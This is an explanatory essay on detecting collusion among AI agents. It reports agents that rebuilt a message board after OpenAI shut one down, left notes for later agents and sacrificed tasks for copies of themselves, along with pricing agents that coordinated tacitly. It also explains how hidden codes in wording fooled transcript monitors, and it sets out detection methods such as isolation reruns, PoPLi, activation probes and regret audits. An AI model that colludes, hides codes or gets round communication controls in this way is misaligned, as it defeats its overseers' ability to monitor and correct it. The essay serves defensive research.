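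Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether a model might behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith discusses two reasons such models might help one another. Models with different goals could bargain to help bring AI systems to power and share that power afterwards. Or models with similar training might end up with similar values, so each would be content to see another succeed. He treats both as more speculative than a model protecting its own goals.

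The incidents and experiments above met few of Drexler's conditions:

| Condition that should hinder collusion | Agents in the Hugging Face attack | Pricing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems | About 95 percent ran one model | Often copies of one model |
| Few ways to communicate | OpenAI intended none, but they found one | Usually none, but they saw one another's prices |
| Little memory | They left files and notes for later agents | They saw past prices |
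| Conflicting aims | One agent's success cost the others nothing | Each could gain briefly by undercutting |
| A reward for exposing others | None | None |

The attack therefore doesn't contradict Drexler's claim about diverse systems. It is evidence against assuming that a developer can reliably keep agents from communicating, because the agents built a new message board after OpenAI had shut one down. The pricing experiments suggest that closing every communication channel may not prevent coordination, since sellers can coordinate by watching prices. Diverse systems may also be hard to obtain, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

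His idea of rewarding exposure remains untested. In all their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. But nobody had offered the agents a reward for reporting, and some wrote that they saw no way to report.

Carlsmith's suggestion about similar values fits agents sacrificing their own tasks for copies of themselves. The sacrifices also fit a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents and many of the agents thought their own tasks were already lost. Both predict roughly the same behaviour, so the sacrifices don't show which is right. The reasoning the investigators quote is mostly about passing a test, not about gaining power after training.

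There is even less evidence on bargaining between systems with different goals. Some agents in the attack kept promises that put them at a disadvantage, but they made them to copies with the same goal. The pricing agents had conflicting interests, and they reached high prices because each round of restraint soon benefited them. A bargain to share power later would require a system to trust others with different goals to keep their word once they no longer needed its help.

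## Tests that separate coordination from similarity in AI systems

Suppose three companies each sell an AI agent that reviews computer code, and a bank has all three review every file before using it. To test them, the bank plants a flaw in each of 1,000 files. Each agent wrongly passes 30 files, or 3 percent. If the agents' mistakes had nothing to do with one another, the expected number of files that all three pass would be:

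1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.027

The bank finds 12 files that all three agents passed. Chance can't plausibly explain that, but a shared blind spot might, because separately trained models make many of the same mistakes. If 12 of the files contain a kind of flaw that none of the agents can recognise, and each agent passes 1.8 percent of the other 988, then each agent passes about 30 files and all three pass about 12 of the same ones. The agents could also have been in contact, for example through comments they leave in a shared log.

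### Rerunning the agents in isolation

The bank can compare these explanations by rerunning the agents in isolation from each other. It starts a fresh copy of each agent with the same instructions and files as before, but removes everything another agent wrote, including notes in shared storage. Some agents used such notes to pick up the work of earlier ones after the Hugging Face attack.

If all three agents still pass about 12 of the same files when isolated, the most likely cause is a shared blind spot. If they pass almost none in common, contact contributed to the earlier overlap. A count of 5 would suggest that a blind spot explains some of the files and contact the rest. Because each agent's answers are partly random, the bank should repeat the isolated run several times. It should also count how many files each agent passes in total when isolated. If an agent's total falls from 30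 with contact to 18 without it, contact had led that agent to pass 12 files it would otherwise have rejected.

The bank can test whether one agent was directing the others by restoring the connections one at a time. If the 12 files come back only when a particular agent can write to the log, that agent's comments are the source, and blocking them should end the problem. If any two connected agents can bring the files back, no single agent is directing the others.

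*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define collusion. Under its strict definition, agents collude only if removing the messages between them would have stopped the harmful act. Because investigators can't always rerun events, the experiments use a looser definition, which requires only that the agents communicated and then acted harmfully. The looser definition could count the bank's agents as colluding when they merely shared a log and a blind spot.

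Isolating the agents can't rule out tacit coordination. Suppose the bank tells each agent how often its verdicts match the majority. Each agent could then learn to guess which files the others will pass. This coordination may survive a rerun that keeps the feedback. Removing the feedback may lower the count even though no agent ever sent a message.

Isolation also can't rule out instructions that someone planted beforehand. Someone with access to all three agents' training could have taught them to pass files from a certain contributor. The isolated agents would still pass the same 12 files, which would look to the bank like an innocent blind spot. To investigate further, the bank can keep each flaw and change other features of the file, such as the contributor's name. If the agents then catch the flaw, it wasn't too hard for them to detect, and something else in the file had affected their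 verdict. If they still miss it, the bank has learned less, because it may have changed the wrong feature.

### Replacing the partner

An investigator may have a record of the agents' messages that looks harmless but contains codes hidden in the wording. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, proposes a test for such codes, called PoPLi. If a message contains a code, rewording it without changing its meaning should change how its intended partner acts, but not how an outsider who reads the same message acts.

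Denamganaï tried this in the simulated market that Agrawal and colleagues had used to study collusion among sellers. Three sellers and three buyers, all running the same DeepSeek model, traded for ten hours. In the markets with a code, a message from seller A starting with S signaled that seller B should hold its asking price, and one starting with L signaled that B should lower it. A's messages came from a script of eight remarks about the market, each with an S version and an L version with the same meaning.

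The test works from saved records:

1. The investigator takes a prompt that B received, including A's message.
2. A language model rewords A's message and keeps its meaning.
3. B's model replies five times to the original prompt and five times to the reworded one.
4. The investigator sorts the replies by whether B lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
5. An outsider goes through the same steps. It is a fresh copy of B's model with B's role and the public history, but without B's private instructions and notes.

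For both B and the outsider, the investigator then calculates how far the rewording changed the replies:

distance = ½ × sum over the four actions of |share with original − share with rewording|

Suppose B holds its price in all five replies to the original message, but holds in two and lowers in three after the rewording. The distance is ½ × (|1 − 0.4| + |0 − 0.6|) = 0.6. If the outsider raises its price in four of five replies to each version and holds in the other, its distance is 0, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged message, since random variation alone produces some difference.

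For comparison, another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether each market contained collusion, once from A's messages alone and once from every seller's messages.

| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| A and B share a bonus | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
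| Shared bonus, and A openly states its plan | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, code and stated plan: hours when they agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The same markets: hours when they conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large wherever B had a code and close to zero elsewhere. Both transcript monitors failed. The one that read only A's messages never flagged collusion, even when A announced its plan. The one that read everything flagged almost every market, including most of those without collusion, and never identified A and B as the colluding pair.

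Some of those flags may not have been mistakes. Denamganaï explains that the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors, which would interest an antitrust lawyer whether or not anyone had told them to. The label "no collusion" fits the sellers' instructions better than their behaviour. Still, a monitor that flags nearly everything can't help an investigator find the hidden pair.

PoPLi also missed the pair that shared a bonus but had no code. It detects the use of a private channel, so it can't detect collusion that comes from shared incentives. It covers only codes that depend on wording. The experiment used one model, one kind of market and a code that the researcher had given the partner.

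The test could also miss a convention that B's model learned in training, because the outsider is a copy of that model and would react to the convention too, shrinking the gap. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs another company's model. A larger gap with that outsider would suggest that the convention is in the weights, which would help when instructions were planted beforehand. Nobody has yet reported a result from this version.

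### Reading the agents' internal activity

While a model works on a text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something about the model from them:

score = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, and the weights d₁, d₂ and so on are fitted to a set of examples to best separate colluders from honest agents. Rose and colleagues built such a set, NARCBench, to test whether probes can detect collusion. In its basic part, four agents vote as a committee on one of 50 questions from fields such as medicine and finance. In half of the runs, two of them first meet in a private channel and agree to steer the vote.

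The researchers then combined the four agents' scores in several ways. One, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. The subtraction cancels anything that raises all four scores equally, such as a habit of the model or a feature of the question, so it partly removes the similarity that comes from sharing weights.

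In a harder part of the benchmark, one agent counts cards at a blackjack table and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The agents invented a new code for each of 20 games. Rose and colleagues measured success as the probability that a random colluding run scores higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of the four models they tested reached 0.99 or 1.00, although the probes were trained only on committee votes. Claude models that read the transcripts couldn't separate the two kinds of game without examples. With examples, Claude Sonnet identified 11 of the 20 colluding games.

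The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the best method on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B caught 38 percent of the colluding runs. The true false-alarm rate is uncertain because these tasks included only 36 honest runs. One false alarm would be a rate of 2.8 percent, and even with none, the true rate could be as high as 8 percent.

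In all these runs the researchers had told some agents to collude, so the probes may have been detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues therefore tested the probes on agents that had not been told to collude. Two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway, which the researchers counted as collusion. Two methods scored 0.73 and 0.64, while the other three scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

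This result does not necessarily show that the probe fails to transfer from instructed to spontaneous collusion. An agent's written reasoning mentioned colluding in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and the researchers say they don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. If many of these approvals were poor judgement, the probe was right not to flag them. To settle this, researchers would need to test the probe on agents whose spontaneous collusion they had confirmed another way, for instance by showing that it stops when the agents lose contact.

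Probes also require access to the model's internal activity. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that organisations whose agents meet on shared systems cannot inspect one another's models. The bank would need help from all three developers, and one of them might be the party it suspects.

### Measuring coordination without messages

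Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups whose agents couldn't exchange messages. Ten agents each named a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's numbers or know the size of the group. If all ten react the same way, the sum jumps back and forth past the target, so the group needs some agents to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

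One of Riedl's measures uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

score = I(group now; group next) − [I(agent 1 now; group next) + I(agent 2 now; group next) + …]

A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. Suppose two agents each write 0 or 1 in every round. Each agent's digits look random, but the two digits alternate between matching and differing. Whether they match now gives 1 bit of information about whether they will match next time, while either digit alone gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If both agents instead alternate between 0 and 1 in step, the pair again gives 1 bit, but so does each digit alone, and the score is 1 − 2 = −1.

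Agents that merely behave alike therefore get a low score, which helps separate coordination from similarity. But agents that all obey the same order would also get a low score, as the three review agents would if a coordinator told them all to pass the same 12 files. This measure is better at detecting a division of labour than a shared order.

To find out how high a score could be by chance, Riedl compared each group's record with shuffled versions of it. Swapping the numbers between agents destroys any lasting roles. Shifting each agent's record in time preserves the agent's habits but breaks its alignment with the others. The police in the port towns could similarly move one town's calendar of fires forward a few weeks and check whether its fires still coincide with those in the next town.

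Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the pooled scores differed from the shuffled versions far more than chance would allow. But only about 3.5 percent of the individual groups had results significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than chance alone would produce, so the pooled result must depend on many slight differences or a few extreme ones. An investigator could learn little from this test about a single suspicious group.

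Another measure, how well three agents' numbers together predicted the group's next result, depended heavily on the instructions. With plain instructions, the numbers had almost no predictive value, and giving each agent an invented personality didn't help. When the instructions also told agents to think about what the others might do, the prediction clearly improved, although the groups didn't solve the task significantly more often. Someone who writes such an instruction can make agents coordinate without choosing any agent's number, and cutting the agents' message channels wouldn't stop the coordination.

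The 2026 paper *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* uses these results to argue for testing claims that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts. The evidence so far comes from one guessing game. Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of mutual information, though Riedl corrected for this in several ways.

### Auditing a seller's prices

Tacit coordination between pricing programs should be visible in the profits they give up. If undercutting a rival would pay, a competitive seller should do it sooner or later. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed that regulators use this to audit a seller's own records. Their measure, calibrated regret, is the most the seller could have gained on average by replacing each price it charged according to a fixed rule, such as "charge 8 whenever you charged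 10":

regret = maximum over all such rules of the average of (profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price)

Suppose a seller pays 4 for each unit and sells 10 units a day at a price of 10, for a daily profit of 60. If it could have sold 20 units a day at a price of 8, it would have earned 80, so its regret, the profit it missed, is 20 a day. A competitive seller would cut its price. If this one never does, it may expect its rivals to retaliate against a price cut, as the programs did in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

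The auditor estimates sales at other prices from the rounds in which the seller's program tried them. The original method works only if the program has some chance of trying every price in each round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the sales figures that give the seller the highest regret the data allow. The seller therefore has to provide enough information to show that it is competing.

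An auditor can run this test without finding a message or knowing who the seller's partner is. Two sellers that keep their prices above the competitive level cannot both have regret close to zero over a long period, so at least one should fail. Hartline and colleagues show that both would pass under a weaker measure, which compares a seller's results only with those of the best single price it could have charged throughout.

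A seller with a badly designed program may fail the audit without coordinating with anyone. Hartline and colleagues accept this because a firm that wants profit has little reason to use such a program. The audit also depends on knowing the seller's costs. If the auditor knows only that a unit costs between 4 and 7, the seller in the example passes, because at a cost of 7 it earns 30 by charging 10 and would earn 20 by charging 8. Regulators would then have to investigate the true cost. The audit needs a lot of data, so it suits online markets with frequent sales better than most other markets.

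A seller that fails the audit may have made an agreement, adjusted to its rivals' behaviour or bought software that sets prices for several firms. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it let them share confidential information and align their rents. An audit of one landlord might show that its rents were too high for a competitive market. To show that RealPage was coordinating the landlords, investigators would also need evidence of how the software worked and what data it shared.

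### Testing whether models are related

The bank may also want to know whether its three review agents are really separate. Two of the developers could have built their agents on the same base model, which would make 12 shared mistakes much less surprising.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers with those of a suspected parent and several unrelated control models. The investigator concludes that the two are related only if the model is significantly more similar to the suspected parent than to any control. The controls guard against mistaking the general resemblance between language models for descent.

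The chance of a false positive grows with the number of comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5 percent risk in each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. The paper uses a standard correction, the Holm–Bonferroni method, to keep the risk for the whole set at 5 percent. To count as significant, the strongest of the 20 results must have at most a 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20) probability of arising by chance, the next strongest at most 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on.

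The test in *Stemma* (2026) requires access to the scores that the known model uses to choose each next word, but only ordinary text replies from the suspect model. A developer could therefore check a rival's product from outside, even if the rival had given its model different instructions. The method assumes that the rival hasn't altered its model to avoid the test.

If the models share a parent, an investigator can look there for planted instructions, because a hidden loyalty in the parent may have passed to its descendants. A shared origin alone doesn't show that anyone is directing the models. If the models are unrelated, someone who wanted to plant the same loyalty in all of them would probably have needed access to each one.

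### Known cases for comparison

Before using these tests on a suspicious group, investigators should try them on agents they know are independent. These controls should match the suspects in everything except contact. If the bank compared its AI reviewers with human ones, the AI agents would probably look coordinated just because they are similar programs. Rose and colleagues also trained a probe to separate one random half of the honest agents from the other. It did little better than guessing, as expected when two groups have no systematic difference.

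Investigators also need agents they know are coordinated, because otherwise a negative result may only mean that the test doesn't work. The bank could tell test copies of its agents to pass certain files whenever a particular comment appears in the log, and then check whether isolation reveals the coordination. Denamganaï made such checks before measuring the gap. In trial runs, B followed the code in 35 of 36 hours, and replaying an unchanged prompt usually gave the same action as the original run.

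Investigators can also use the independent controls to set a false-alarm rate in advance. Ghanem proposes running the detector on control episodes and placing the threshold so that only 1 percent or 0.1 percent of them exceed it. A rate of 0.1 percent requires well over a thousand control episodes, because a thousand would include only one false alarm from which to estimate the rate. The rate holds only if the controls resemble the agents that people actually use.

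### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company hosts 10,000 groups of AI agents, and the agents in 10 of these groups are secretly coordinating. It uses a test with the figures that Rose and colleagues reported for their harder tasks, which catches 38 percent of coordinated groups and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The test will catch about 4 coordinated groups and flag about 100 innocent ones. By Bayes' rule:

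share of alarms that are real = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of groups that coordinate, r is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on p:

| Coordinated groups per 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 99.9 | 4% |
| 100 | 38 | 99 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 90 | 81% |

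An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 38 in every row, but when coordination is rare, an alarm still doesn't make it probable. Even a test that caught all 10 coordinated groups would produce about ten false alarms for each true one.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few coordinated groups. With 10 coordinated groups in 10,000 and a test that catches 38 percent of them, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent before half the alarms were real. The test's developers would need about 7,900 control runs without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low. None of the experiments described here had close to that many control runs.

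It is easier to use a quick test first and a more careful one afterwards. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators in electricity markets and public procurement use statistical screens to pick out suspicious bids for a deeper audit. The hosting company could likewise rerun its 104 or so flagged groups in isolation. If the rerun confirmed 90 percent of the coordinated groups and wrongly implicated 5 percent of the others, about 8 groups would remain, of which 3 or 4 would be coordinating. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If an unusual task makes innocent agents look suspicious in both, more false alarms will remain.

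A company that repeats a test every hour will also accumulate false alarms. Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit them, though they haven't yet tried it on a large scale. The monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. It raises an alarm only if the value reaches 100. If the likelihood ratios are right, an innocent group has at most a 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

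By the rule used for the port towns, an alarm with a 4 percent chance of being real justifies a rerun in isolation if missing a coordinated group would do more than about 26 times as much harm as an unnecessary rerun. Permanently shutting down a customer's agents would require stronger evidence.
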